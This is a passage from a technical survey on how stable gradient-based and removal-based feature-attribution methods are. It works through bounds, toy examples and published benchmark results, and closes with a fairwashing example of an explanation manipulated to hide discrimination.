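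SmoothGrad does better on the relative measure because its two clouds overlap. Two Gaussian clouds of width 0.1 with centres 0.02 apart share 92% of their weight, so the two maps average mostly the same slopes. A long integration path covers more of the model than a single point does, but the paths for two neighbouring inputs share only the baseline.

Relative measures can also make SmoothGrad look unstable where its map is almost zero. If the input moves from (0.5, 0.01) to (0.5, −0.01), on the flat side and far from the kink, SmoothGrad's scores fall from 0.00026 to 0.00016, a relative change of 41%.

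### A bound for Gaussian averaging

The overlap argument leads to a general bound. Let $p$ be the density of Gaussian noise with width $\sigma$. With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad's map at $x$ is a weighted average of the gradients at all points $z$:

$$\phi(x)=\int\nabla f(z)\,p(z-x)\,dz$$

Moving the input to $y$ leaves every gradient as it was and changes only the weights:

$$\phi(y)-\phi(x)=\int\nabla f(z)\,\big[p(z-y)-p(z-x)\big]\,dz$$

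If the model has Lipschitz constant $L$, no gradient is longer than $L$. The change in the map is therefore at most $L$ times the total change in the weights. For two Gaussians a distance $\|y-x\|$ apart, that total is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\|y-x\|/\sigma$, which gives

$$\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|\le\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\frac{L}{\sigma}\;\|y-x\|$$

The constant $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ is about 0.80. The bound does not require a limit on curvature, so it holds for ReLU networks. It also does not grow with the number of features. For the kink model, $L=\sqrt2$ and $\sigma=0.1$ give a bound of 11.3, about 2.8 times the measured 4.0.

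No smaller constant works for every model. The gradient of $f(x)=|x|$ jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and the averaged gradient has a slope of exactly $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ there. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a bound of $h_{\max}/(2\sigma)$, where $h_{\max}$ is the maximum length of the gradient. For $|x|$, that bound is $0.5/\sigma$, which is too low. The bound becomes correct if $h_{\max}$ is instead the largest difference between two gradients, which is 2 for $|x|$.

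The bound also implies that SmoothGrad is more stable than the plain gradient near a kink, where the gradient's Lipschitz constant has no upper limit but SmoothGrad's is at most $0.8L/\sigma$.

Between kinks, SmoothGrad can be less stable than the gradient. At (0.5, 0.7) in the example, the gradient stays at (1, 1) under small steps, but some of SmoothGrad's samples fall beyond the kink, so its map changes by about 1.5 per unit step in $x_2$. Over all inputs, SmoothGrad's constant cannot exceed the gradient's, because an average of changes is no larger than the largest of them.

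The bound is informative only for steps shorter than about $2.5\sigma$, because two averages of gradients no longer than $L$ can't differ by more than $2L$. Adding uniform noise of up to 0.1 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image moves it a distance of 22, far more than 2.5 times any usual $\sigma$, so the bound can't explain SmoothGrad's advantage under such noise. The overlap argument still might, because the noise typically moves the image by only 0.06 in any one direction. If each kink depends on a single direction, as in the example, a cloud of width 0.1 still covers most of the movement along that direction.

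### Smoothing other methods, and smoothing without gradients

Yeh and colleagues extend this idea to any attribution method by averaging its maps over a neighbourhood of the input. If the neighbourhood keeps its shape as the input moves, the averaged map's max-sensitivity is at most the average of the original map's max-sensitivities across the neighbourhood. Averaging therefore lowers max-sensitivity at inputs where it was above the neighbourhood average, but may raise it where it was below, as at (0.5, 0.7).

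The averaging doesn't have to use gradients, as the agreement between SmoothGrad and C-LIME, the continuous version of LIME, shows. To see why the two agree, suppose someone fits a straight line by least squares to the model's outputs on Gaussian copies of the input. With many copies, the coefficient of feature $i$ approaches the left-hand side below, and integration by parts turns it into SmoothGrad's score:

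$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_i\,f(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\Big]$$

For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at zero, the left side is half the noise variance divided by the noise variance, or 1/2. The right side is also 1/2, because the slope is 1 at half the copies and 0 at the rest.

The two methods sample the same noisy copies of the input and produce the same map, although one uses the model's outputs and the other uses its slopes. The usual division into gradient-based and removal-based methods is therefore a poor guide to stability. But the result does not cover LIME as people use it on images, where it blanks out whole superpixels instead of adding Gaussian noise. Locality also does not explain why LIME and RISE ranked at opposite ends of the benchmark, since both use many heavily altered images.

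### Frequencies: what differentiation amplifies and averaging removes

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) give a more detailed account in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describing the model as a sum of waves. They analyse how the output oscillates as a pixel's value changes. A high frequency means that the output rises and falls many times over a small range of pixel values, not that the photograph contains fine detail.

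Differentiating a wave multiplies its height by $2\pi\omega$, where $\omega$ is its frequency. Averaging it over Gaussian noise multiplies its height by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$. Suppose a model with one feature has a large slow wave and a small fast one:

$$f(x)=\sin(2\pi x)+0.01\sin(200\pi x)$$

| Wave | Height in the output | Height in the gradient | Fastest change in the gradient | Share left after averaging with $\sigma=0.01$ |
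|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, frequency 1 | 1 | 6.28 | 39.5 | 99.8% |
| Fast, frequency 100 | 0.01 | 6.28 | 3,948 | 3 billionths |

The fast wave accounts for about 1% of the output, half of the gradient and 99% of the gradient's instability. Averaging over a narrow cloud of inputs removes the fast wave and leaves the slow wave almost intact. SmoothGrad can therefore gain so much stability while appearing to lose little, provided that the model has small, fast waves like this one.

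The gradient and the noise together form a band-pass filter, which weakens frequencies that are too low or too high. With $\sigma=0.1$, the filter is strongest at a frequency of about 1.6, and doubling $\sigma$ halves this frequency. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that two noise levels can give contradictory maps for the same model and input, because each shows a different band.

The paper also applies its filter to averages of squared gradients, which it recommends. The formula printed for this case multiplies the model's spectrum by the noise's, but the spectrum of a product of functions is a convolution. This matters because positive and negative slopes cancel when averaged, while their squares do not. In the example, the fast wave's squared slope averages about 20 however wide the cloud is. Overlap between the clouds can still make a squared map change slowly, but the small fast wave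 will contribute about as much to it as the large slow one. The filter explanation therefore fits signed SmoothGrad but not its squared version.

For integrated gradients, Mehrpanah and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a rectangle that covers the path evenly. Averaging over a rectangle weakens a wave only in proportion to its frequency, which roughly offsets the gradient's amplification. With one feature, the two effects cancel completely and the score is $f(x)-f(x')$. In the example, this score changes at a rate of at most 12.6, compared with almost 4,000 for the gradient.

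With more than one feature, the path averages only the waves that it crosses. Suppose $f=0.01\sin\big(200\pi(x_1-x_2)\big)$ with a zero baseline. On the path to (1, 1), $x_1-x_2$ is always zero, which keeps the slope at its maximum, so the map is (6.28, −6.28). The path to (1.005, 1) crosses exactly half a wave, over which the slope averages zero, so the map is (0, 0). The output is zero at both points and never exceeds 0.01. SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.01$ gives almost exactly (0, 0) at both, because its samples spread in every direction, including across the waves.

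Integrated gradients may have no consistent advantage over the gradient in the benchmark because an image network's output can oscillate in thousands of directions, and a single line averages over few of them. To test this, researchers could average slopes over a line and over a cloud of points at the same typical distance from the input, without multiplying by the input in either case. If this explanation is right, the cloud average should be more stable, and the line average should help mainly with oscillations along the line.

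### Absolute and relative stability in real networks

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) compare absolute and relative change. They tested six pretrained networks on 100 ImageNet images, making 50 noisy copies of each image by adding uniform noise of up to 0.1 per value. In the table, absolute change is max-sensitivity on unnormalised maps. Relative change is the map's change as a fraction of the map's length, divided by the input's change as a fraction of the input's length. IDGI is a variant of integrated gradients that weights features by their squared gradients, and ERIG is the new method.

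| Method | ResNet101, absolute | ResNet101, relative | ViT-Base, absolute | ViT-Base, relative | EVA-02, absolute | EVA-02, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 | 0.468 | 20.6 | 0.656 | 134.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 | 0.045 | 12.5 | 0.044 | 16.8 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 18.7 | 0.009 | 15.9 | 0.005 | 13.4 |
| ERIG | 0.00009 | 1.1 | 0.0003 | 4.9 | 0.00007 | 1.6 |

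Measured by absolute change, SmoothGrad is 5 to 17 times as stable as integrated gradients on all six networks. Measured by relative change, it is more stable on four and less stable on ResNet101 and MobileNetV4. Differences in scale evidently account for part of the absolute gap. The test did not include the plain gradient, so these results don't show how much either form of averaging helped.

### Entropy-weighted paths

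ERIG keeps the path of integrated gradients but changes how it shares out the output. At each step along the path, the output rises or falls by a small amount $df$, and feature $i$ receives a fraction $w_i$ of it:

$$\phi_i=\int w_i\,df,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to feature $i$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Myana and colleagues derive the weights by maximizing their entropy, which makes them as even as possible, while requiring a set amount of weight on features with large squared gradients. Raising $\tau$ shifts the weights from almost entirely on the feature with the steepest slope to equal shares for all features.

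Their theorem splits the change in the map into two parts. One comes from the change in the output along the path and the other from the change in the weights. For a perturbation $\eta$, a path of length $\ell$, and a model whose output and gradient have Lipschitz constants $L_f$ and $L_g$, the bound is

$$\|\Delta\phi\|\le\Big(L_f+\tfrac12L_g\,\ell+\frac{L_f^2L_g\,\ell}{2\tau}\Big)\|\eta\|$$

plus terms that are negligible for small perturbations. Only the last term in the brackets depends on $\tau$. If $L_f=10$, $L_g=2$ and $\ell=10$, the bound per unit of input change is 353 at $\tau=3$ and 53 at $\tau=30$. It never falls below 20.

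The theorem requires a finite $L_g$, which ReLU networks don't have. Myana and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to a Gaussian-smoothed copy of the network, whose gradient satisfies the averaging bound above. The guarantee then applies to the copy's map, and it weakens as the noise width shrinks and the copy approaches the original. They also say that $L_f$ and $L_g$ are generally intractable to compute for deep networks, so they chose $\tau=3$ by experiment.

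When measured on ResNet101, ERIG is about 8,000 times as stable as integrated gradients by absolute change and 28 times as stable by relative change. Myana and colleagues report that the advantage persists when they choose the perturbation directions adversarially.

Much of this may come from maps that are close to constant. At $\tau=3$, a pixel with a gradient of 0.1 gets only 0.3% more weight than one with a gradient of zero. A standard colour image has 150,528 values, so if the model's output is a probability, dividing it equally gives each value at most about 7 millionths. The noise estimate that Myana and colleagues report for ERIG on ResNet101 implies that neighbouring scores typically differ by about 4 billionths, roughly a thousandth of that share. Although their estimator is designed for fine-grained noise and could miss broad differences between regions, these figures suggest that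 most of the map's length is a constant background.

A constant background makes a map look stable even by relative measures, because its length adds to the denominator and it changes only when the model's output does. The useful information is in the small differences added to this background. These differences evidently survive, since ERIG scores about the same as IDGI on tests that use only the ranking of the pixels, and it locates objects better than integrated gradients does. But software stretches the map to fill the colour scale before a user sees it, which removes the background and magnifies the differences.

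One of the paper's experiments supports this reading. When Myana and colleagues lowered the temperature along the path, from $10^{10}$ at the baseline to $10^{-10}$ at the image, the weights became highly concentrated near the end. The relative change on ResNet101 rose from 1.1 to 104.7, worse than ordinary integrated gradients. A decisive test would subtract each map's mean and rescale it to length 1 before measuring stability.

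In the kink example, where both features have the same slope, ERIG gives (0.005, 0.005) and then (0, 0). Its relative change is 100% at every temperature, because its scores must also add up to the change in the output.

### Does a wide average still describe the model?

Because SmoothGrad averages gradients, its map describes a blurred version of the model, and blurring can remove behaviour that matters. For $f=x_1+0.2\sin(10x_2)$ at (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 2), but SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.5$ gives almost exactly (1, 0). Yet raising $x_2$ by 0.16 raises the output by 0.2, so the second feature is relevant. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* cites evidence that smoothing can drastically reduce faithfulness.

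Yeh and colleagues argue that smoothing can improve faithfulness as well as stability. They measure faithfulness with a quantity called infidelity, which is lower for more faithful maps:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi-\big(f(x)-f(x-I)\big)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random perturbation, typically a large one such as removing a patch. The first term is the drop in output that the map predicts when $I$ is subtracted from the input, and the second is the actual drop. The map that minimises infidelity is a weighted average of slopes along the lines between the input and the perturbed inputs. As the perturbations shrink towards zero, this map becomes the plain gradient. Yeh and colleagues recover occlusion by choosing other distributions of $I$, as well as the Shapley value after multiplying the map by the input.

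In the kink example, suppose the input is (0.5, 0.51) and $I$ changes $x_2$ by 0.1 or 0.001 in either direction, with equal probability.

| Size of the perturbation | Best score for $x_2$ | Infidelity of the gradient (score 1) | Infidelity of SmoothGrad (score 0.528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.00405 | 0.00203 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0.0000002 |

For the larger perturbation, SmoothGrad has half the infidelity of the gradient and is almost optimal, while the gradient is exactly right for the smaller one. Neither map is more faithful in general, because each describes the model over a different range. A wide average misleads when its width doesn't match the size of the change the user is asking about. In the sine wave example, the user wanted to know about a change of 0.16, but the cloud had a width of 0.5.

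This also limits what Yeh and colleagues' theory can guarantee. They report that smoothing improved both measures in most cases. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* notes that the guaranteed gain in faithfulness depends on assumptions. The example suggests why some assumptions are necessary, since no single noise width can minimise infidelity for every size of perturbation.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tried to measure how much faithfulness an explanation loses through smoothing. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the original model's gradient and the smoothed model's, averaged over the data. Most methods don't provide the smoothed model explicitly, so as a substitute they calculated the average spatial frequency of each method's map, which is high for grainy maps and low for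 smooth ones, and took the difference between it and the gradient map's average frequency. The table shows these differences, multiplied by 10,000, for about 1,000 images. The small convolutional networks were trained on Imagenette and differ in their activation functions.

| Method | Small network, ReLU | Small network, softplus | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient's average frequency | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
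| Gap for SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Gap for integrated gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Gap for Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

SmoothGrad lowers the average frequency by 27% on the small ReLU network but by less than 1% on ViT-B/16. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, it cut the gradient's max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16 from 2.69 to 0.70. Together, these figures suggest that SmoothGrad makes the gradient much more stable on the vision transformer while barely lowering the average frequency. The softplus column also shows that averaging removes less when the model is smoother, as the curvature explanation would predict.

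However, the substitute measures only how grainy a map is. Moving every score ten pixels to the left would leave the average frequency unchanged, so a map could highlight the wrong object and still have a gap of zero. Integrated gradients has small gaps throughout, although it uses inputs as distant as a black image. The definition also gives the plain gradient a gap of zero automatically. This treats the slope at a single point as the correct description of the model, which is wrong for a perturbation of 0.1 in the kink example.

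Results from Myana and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's drawback may be larger. They revealed an image's pixels in order of their scores and measured how quickly the model's confidence rose. SmoothGrad scored lowest of six methods on all six networks. On ResNet101 it scored 0.18, against 0.40 for integrated gradients. But the other methods all divide a change in output among the pixels, while SmoothGrad averages slopes. The comparison did not include the plain gradient, so the low score could come from using slopes at all, and averaging them may have raised or lowered it.

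### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients and occlusion consult a region that ends at the baseline, so their stability depends on where the baseline is. Changing it from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in the kink example gives these results for the same step across the kink:

| Method | Baseline | First map | Second map | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | (0.005, 0.005) | (0, 0) | 100% |
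| Integrated gradients | (1, 1) | (−0.50, −0.49) | (−0.495, −0.505) | 2.2% |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | (0.01, 0.01) | (0, 0) | 100% |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (−0.50, −0.49) | (−0.49, −0.50) | 2.0% |

With the baseline at (1, 1), where the output is 1, the scores account for a fall of about 1 instead of a rise of 0.01. The effect of the same kink is now small relative to the total, but the absolute change per unit of input rises for integrated gradients, from 0.35 to 0.79. A single step at one kink can therefore count as evidence for or against a method's stability, depending on the baseline and the measure.

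Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) exposed a different dependence in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. As Dombrowski and colleagues describe it, their test adds a constant to every input and adjusts the biases of the network's first layer to cancel the shift. The adjusted network makes the same predictions on the shifted data as the original network made on the unshifted data, but some methods produce different maps.

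For example, the linear model $f=2x_1+x_2$ outputs 5 for the input (1, 3). Adding 2 to each feature changes the input to (3, 5), and subtracting 6 from the model's output restores it to 5. The gradient is (2, 1) for both models. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (2, 3) for the original model and (6, 5) for the shifted one, so the ranking of the two features reverses even though the prediction has not changed.

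The map changes because zero no longer means the same thing. The old baseline corresponds to (2, 2) in the shifted data, and using that point as the baseline restores the map to (2, 3). SmoothGrad passes the test without adjustment because its cloud moves with the input. Integrated gradients passes only if the baseline moves with the data, for example if the user defines it as the darkest possible image instead of the number zero.

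Myana and colleagues tested ERIG with twelve baselines on two networks and found no general ranking of the baselines. On EVA-02, a vision transformer, a baseline of one random colour per image gave almost the same stability as black. On ResNet101, the random colour raised the relative change from 1.1 to 89.6, while white, the average colour and Gaussian noise all kept it below 3. Randomly rearranging windows of the image made the maps much less stable on both networks. A path method's stability score therefore depends on its baseline, and a result for one network is weak evidence about another.

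## Linearity: when it gives stability and when it does not

Whether linearity makes attribution maps stable depends on which of three properties the word refers to. The gradient and SmoothGrad are both linear in the model before taking absolute values, but SmoothGrad is much more stable. On 565 images and ViT-B/16, *Playing the network backward* reports a mean max-sensitivity of 1.29 for the gradient (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.35) and 0.60 for SmoothGrad.

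### Three meanings of linearity

A model is linear if its output is a weighted sum of its features, such as $f=2x_1+x_2$. The gradient map of this model is (2, 1) at every input, so it is perfectly stable. Occlusion with a zero baseline gives $(2x_1, x_2)$, which changes at most twice as fast as the input. Consistent with this, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP gave neighbouring points nearly the same scores when the classifier was linear. In a ReLU network, this stability lasts only until the input reaches the nearest point where a ReLU switches on or off and the gradient jumps.

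An attribution method is linear in the model if the map of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their maps. The gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP are all linear in this sense, however complicated the model is. For example, averaging the maps of five networks gives the map of their average output. But linearity does not limit how much the map changes when someone adds a small component to the model.

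Some attribution methods compute each score as a fixed weighted sum of the model's outputs on the original input and altered versions of it, with weights chosen in advance. Occlusion, the simplest case, subtracts the output on an altered input from the output on the original, so the weights are 1 and −1. Every such method is linear in the model, but some linear methods are not fixed weighted sums.

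### Bounded and unbounded operations

Adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a model with one feature changes the output by at most 0.001, but it changes the gradient by $\cos(1000x)$, which can be as large as 1. An occlusion score is the difference between two outputs, so it changes by at most 0.002.

The gradient and occlusion are both linear in the model, but only occlusion is bounded, meaning that its result changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the model's output. For occlusion the multiple is 2. The gradient has no such multiple, because adding a wave of height $a$ to the output can change the slope by $1/a$, and $a$ can be arbitrarily small.

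For a weighted sum of outputs, the multiple for each score is the total size of its weights. This shows what goes wrong with the gradient. Estimating a slope from two nearby points means calculating

$$\frac{f(x+h)-f(x-h)}{2h}$$

The two weights have a total size of $1/h$, which is 1,000 for $h=0.001$. The gradient is the limit as $h$ goes to zero, so its weights grow without bound.

SmoothGrad avoids this. As its agreement with C-LIME showed, its score with unlimited samples is a weighted sum of outputs, the average of $\varepsilon_i f(x+\varepsilon)/\sigma^2$. The weights' absolute values sum to $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, or about 8 for $\sigma=0.1$, so the sine wave could change the score by at most 0.008. For integrated gradients, the change is bounded when the model has one feature but not when it has more, because a tiny wave with crests parallel to the path can have large partial derivatives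 all along it.

Boundedness limits the effect of changes to the model, but it can also limit the effect of changes to the input. Moving the input by $\delta$ has the same effect on SmoothGrad's map as keeping the input fixed and shifting the whole model by $-\delta$. If the model has a Lipschitz constant $L$, the shift changes its output by at most $L\|\delta\|$ anywhere. The map therefore changes by at most $0.8L\|\delta\|/\sigma$, the same bound that the overlap of the two noise clouds gives. This argument fails for the gradient because taking the gradient is an unbounded operation.

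### Removal-based maps as a matrix

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, extend this reasoning to a whole family of methods. They describe each removal-based method by two choices. One is how to fill in the removed features:

- baseline removal uses fixed reference values
- marginal removal averages over values drawn from the whole dataset
- conditional removal averages over values that are plausible given the features that remain

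The other choice is how to combine the outputs. Let $v$ be the list of the model's outputs for every subset of features, which has $2^d$ entries for $d$ features. The attribution map is then

$$\phi=Av$$

where $A$ is a matrix with one row per feature, and its entries do not depend on the model or the input. For the product model $f=x_1x_2$ at (3, 4) with a zero baseline, the outputs for no features, the first, the second and both are (0, 0, 0, 12). The first feature's row is (0, 0, −1, 1) for occlusion, which gives 12. For SHAP it is (−½, ½, −½, ½), which gives 6. LIME also fits this form if it uses every subset and has no penalty that forces scores to zero, because the coefficients of a least-squares fit are a fixed matrix times the data.

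The stability argument then has two steps. The first limits how much any entry of $v$ can change when the input moves. If the model has a Lipschitz constant $L$ over all possible inputs, then under baseline or marginal removal each entry changes by at most $L$ times the distance the input moves. Under conditional removal, the constant is $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the largest absolute value of the model's output and $M$ measures how fast the distribution of the missing features changes as the remaining features change.

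The second step limits how much $A$ can amplify those changes. In each row of $A$ for SHAP or occlusion, the positive weights add up to 1 and the negative weights to −1. If no output changes by more than $\eta$, each score changes by at most $2\eta$, and a map of $d$ scores changes by at most $2\sqrt d\,\eta$. RISE has only positive weights, so its limit is $\sqrt d\,\eta$.

Combining the steps gives the paper's two main theorems. The first covers a change of input from $x$ to $y$, and the second a change of model from $f$ to $\tilde f$:

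$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,y)\|\le h\,L'\,\|x-y\|$$

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(\tilde f,x)\|\le h\,\max|f-\tilde f|$$

The factor $h$ is $2\sqrt d$ or $\sqrt d$, depending on the method, and $L'$ is $L$ or $L+2BM$, depending on the type of removal. The maximum in the second theorem is over all possible inputs for baseline and marginal removal, but only over realistic inputs for conditional removal.

Neither theorem requires the model to have a gradient, so both hold at the kinks of a ReLU network. For the kink model in the discussion of locality, the first theorem bounds the change in an occlusion map at 4 per unit of input change, and the actual change was 0.71.

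### The trade-off in conditional removal

Conditional removal has a worse constant for input changes but a weaker requirement for model changes. To see why, suppose two features average zero and are equal at every point in the data, so conditional removal replaces a missing feature with the value of the other. The table shows the Shapley scores for two models that make the same prediction on all the data.

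| Removal | $f=x_1$ at (1, 1) | $f=x_1$ at (1, 1.1) | $f=x_2$ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Conditional | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The model $f=x_1$ does not depend on the second feature, so changing that feature has no effect on the baseline map. The change does affect the conditional map, because the second feature's value is used to infer the first when the first is missing. Replacing the model with $f=x_2$ swaps the two features' attributions in the baseline map, because setting one feature to zero creates an input like (1, 0), where the two models give different outputs. Conditional removal never creates such an input, so the conditional map stays the same.

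The constant $M$ can exaggerate the cost. For standardised Gaussian features, two of which have a correlation of $\rho$ while any others are independent, the formula of Lin and colleagues gives

$$M=\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho^2}}$$

This is 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5, 5.0 at 0.99, and infinite at 1. In the example, though, where the correlation is 1, a step of 0.1 moved the conditional map by only 0.07. Lin and colleagues attribute the infinite value to a loose inequality in their estimate of $M$. Another cause is the distance they use between distributions, which treats two narrow distributions as completely different if they do not overlap, even if one fills in 1.0 and the other 1.1.

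### Experiments with weight decay and altered models

Lin and colleagues first tested the theorems on a logistic regression with four artificial features, two of them perfectly correlated. The changes in Shapley maps stayed below the theoretical limit for baseline and marginal removal, and were largest for conditional removal. When they multiplied the model's coefficients by factors from 0.05 to 2, the largest changes grew in proportion, as expected from the theory. They then compared models with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1), which make identical predictions when the first two features are equal. The two models' maps barely differed under conditional removal but could differ greatly under baseline and marginal removal.

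They also trained neural networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that lowers an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The datasets were a table of 11 features for 4,898 white wines, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. On all four, stronger weight decay made the maps change less under random input noise. For the wine data and MNIST, the improvement also appeared when they compared maps by correlation, so smaller scores alone did not explain it. Accuracy changed little except on Imagenette, where strong weight decay reduced it.

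This is good evidence that a change in training can make removal-based maps more stable, but weaker evidence that the Lipschitz constant is the cause. As Lin and colleagues point out, smaller weights also lower an upper bound on the Hessian, and weight decay makes gradient maps more stable too.

In the last experiment, Lin and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working backward. On the wine data, the correlation between the original and new maps fell to near zero for the removal-based methods but stayed around 0.5 for integrated gradients and gradient times input. They say their second theorem suggests this result. The experiment does show that removal-based maps depend on the model's weights, but this does not follow from the theorem, because a constant map would satisfy it too.

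### What the bound says about the ranking of methods

The theorems give the same factor, $2\sqrt d$, for SHAP, occlusion and the Banzhaf value, which resembles the Shapley value but gives every subset equal weight. They therefore cannot explain why one of these methods would be more stable than another. Lin and colleagues say their bounds are often far too high because they rely on the steepest slope anywhere in the input space.

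The methods do differ in another measure, the spectral norm of $A$, which is the largest possible ratio of the length of the change in the map to the length of the change in the whole list of outputs. Among methods that average a feature's contributions and treat features symmetrically, the Banzhaf value has the lowest spectral norm and occlusion the highest. The Shapley value has the lowest among methods whose scores must add up to the total change in output. But the main theorems limit the change in each output, not the length of the change in the whole list, so these results do not apply to them directly.

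Combining the two measures gives sharper limits. With 11 features there are 2,048 outputs. If each changes by at most $\eta$, the Euclidean length of the change in the whole list is at most $\sqrt{2048}\,\eta$, or about $45\eta$. Multiplying this by the Banzhaf value's spectral norm of 0.044 limits the change in the attributions to $2\eta$, compared with $6.6\eta$ in the theorem.

The Shapley value needs a different calculation. Consider the change in the map along any one direction of length 1. The weights on subsets of size $s$ mostly cancel, and together those subsets contribute at most

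$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{d-1}}\;\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{s(d-s)}}$$

apart from a small term for the empty and full sets. Adding these contributions over all sizes gives a limit that stays below $\pi\eta$ however many features there are. The table gives the results for 11 features.

| Method | Factor in the theorems | Spectral norm | Sharper limit on the map's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 6.6 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
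| Shapley value | 6.6 | 0.43 | 2.4 |
| Banzhaf value | 6.6 | 0.044 | 2 |
| RISE | 3.3 | 0.077 | 3.3 |

Occlusion reaches its limit when the output for the full input rises by $\eta$ and the output for every input with one missing feature falls by $\eta$, because every score then rises by $2\eta$. In the worst case, occlusion is therefore less stable than exact Shapley values, and the gap grows with the number of features. This does not prove that occlusion is less stable on any particular network, because outputs for similar inputs normally change together, and equal changes cancel in all three methods that take differences. Researchers could test whether occlusion is less stable in practice on the wine data, for which Lin and colleagues already computed exact maps from all 2,048 subsets.

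### RISE, LIME and models that are smooth on the data

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* gives RISE the same advantage, with half the constant of SHAP and occlusion. But in its experiments, RISE was consistently less stable than SHAP and CXPlain, a method that scores features by removing them one at a time. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, however, RISE's max-sensitivity was 2.3 to 5.3 times lower than occlusion's on all eight backbones.

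Scale may explain part of the disagreement. If noise raises the model's output by 0.01 for every subset of an image's 64 patches, occlusion and SHAP maps do not change, because they depend only on differences between outputs. Every RISE score rises by 0.01, which moves the map by a distance of 0.08. By raw distance, which the probabilistic paper uses, only RISE changes. But if every RISE score is about 0.5, the map has a length of about 4, so its relative change is only about 2%. RISE's near-uniform maps could therefore look stable in a benchmark that divides the change by the map's length.

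The probabilistic paper's guarantee requires the Lipschitz condition to hold only with a certain probability for nearby pairs of inputs from the data. This suits neural networks better than requiring a single constant for all inputs. For RISE, however, the paper proves its result only for models that always satisfy the condition.

However, removal-based methods also query the model on inputs outside the data. Suppose $x_1$ is always between 1 and 2 in the data, and the model always outputs 0 there. When occlusion sets $x_1$ to 0, the model outputs 1 if $x_2$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The model is smooth on the data, but the occlusion score for $x_1$ jumps from 0 to −1 as $x_2$ crosses 0.5. This contradicts the paper's theorem for methods that remove one feature at a time, which is stated without further assumptions. For SHAP, the paper assumes that the data distribution includes inputs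 with removed features, but only very rarely. Rare inputs barely affect the overall probability, so the model could still be erratic on them. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring smoothness over all inputs, which is one reason their bounds are so conservative.

The paper's main experiment compared three versions of a four-layer network, with strong, weak and no limits on the Lipschitz constant of each layer. SHAP, RISE and CXPlain all produced more stable maps on the more constrained versions. As with weight decay, this shows that the model affects stability, but it does not explain the differences between methods.

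LIME is a bigger problem for the linear explanation. In its ideal form it is a bounded, fixed weighted sum, but it has the worst average rank in the benchmark. This may be because of sampling error, or because its weights are not fixed in practice. On images, LIME usually groups pixels with a segmentation algorithm, so noise can move the boundaries and change which inputs it tests. On tabular data, it can sort values into bins. According to the paper, two arbitrarily close inputs on either side of a bin boundary can then receive completely different explanations, however smooth the model is.

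### Model changes that are invisible on the data

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show how someone could exploit the gap between the data and the rest of the input space. In their example, a bank approves loans with a model that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The gradient map shows the discrimination immediately. The bank then adds taxes as a third feature, which always equal 0.4 times income, and adds this term to the model's score:

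$$1000\,(0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes})$$

The term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient map is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which suggests that only the financial features matter.

Linearity in the model makes this manipulation easy. To turn one map into another, the bank only has to add a component that is zero on the data and whose own map is the difference between the two. For the gradient, this component can also be tiny everywhere else, like the sine wave. The occlusion map changes in this example too, because replacing taxes with zero while keeping income creates an applicant who could not exist. But the model's score for that applicant has to change by hundreds, so an auditor would find the difference by comparing the two models at the altered inputs. Conditional removal would leave the map unchanged, because the values it fills in always follow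 the tax rule.

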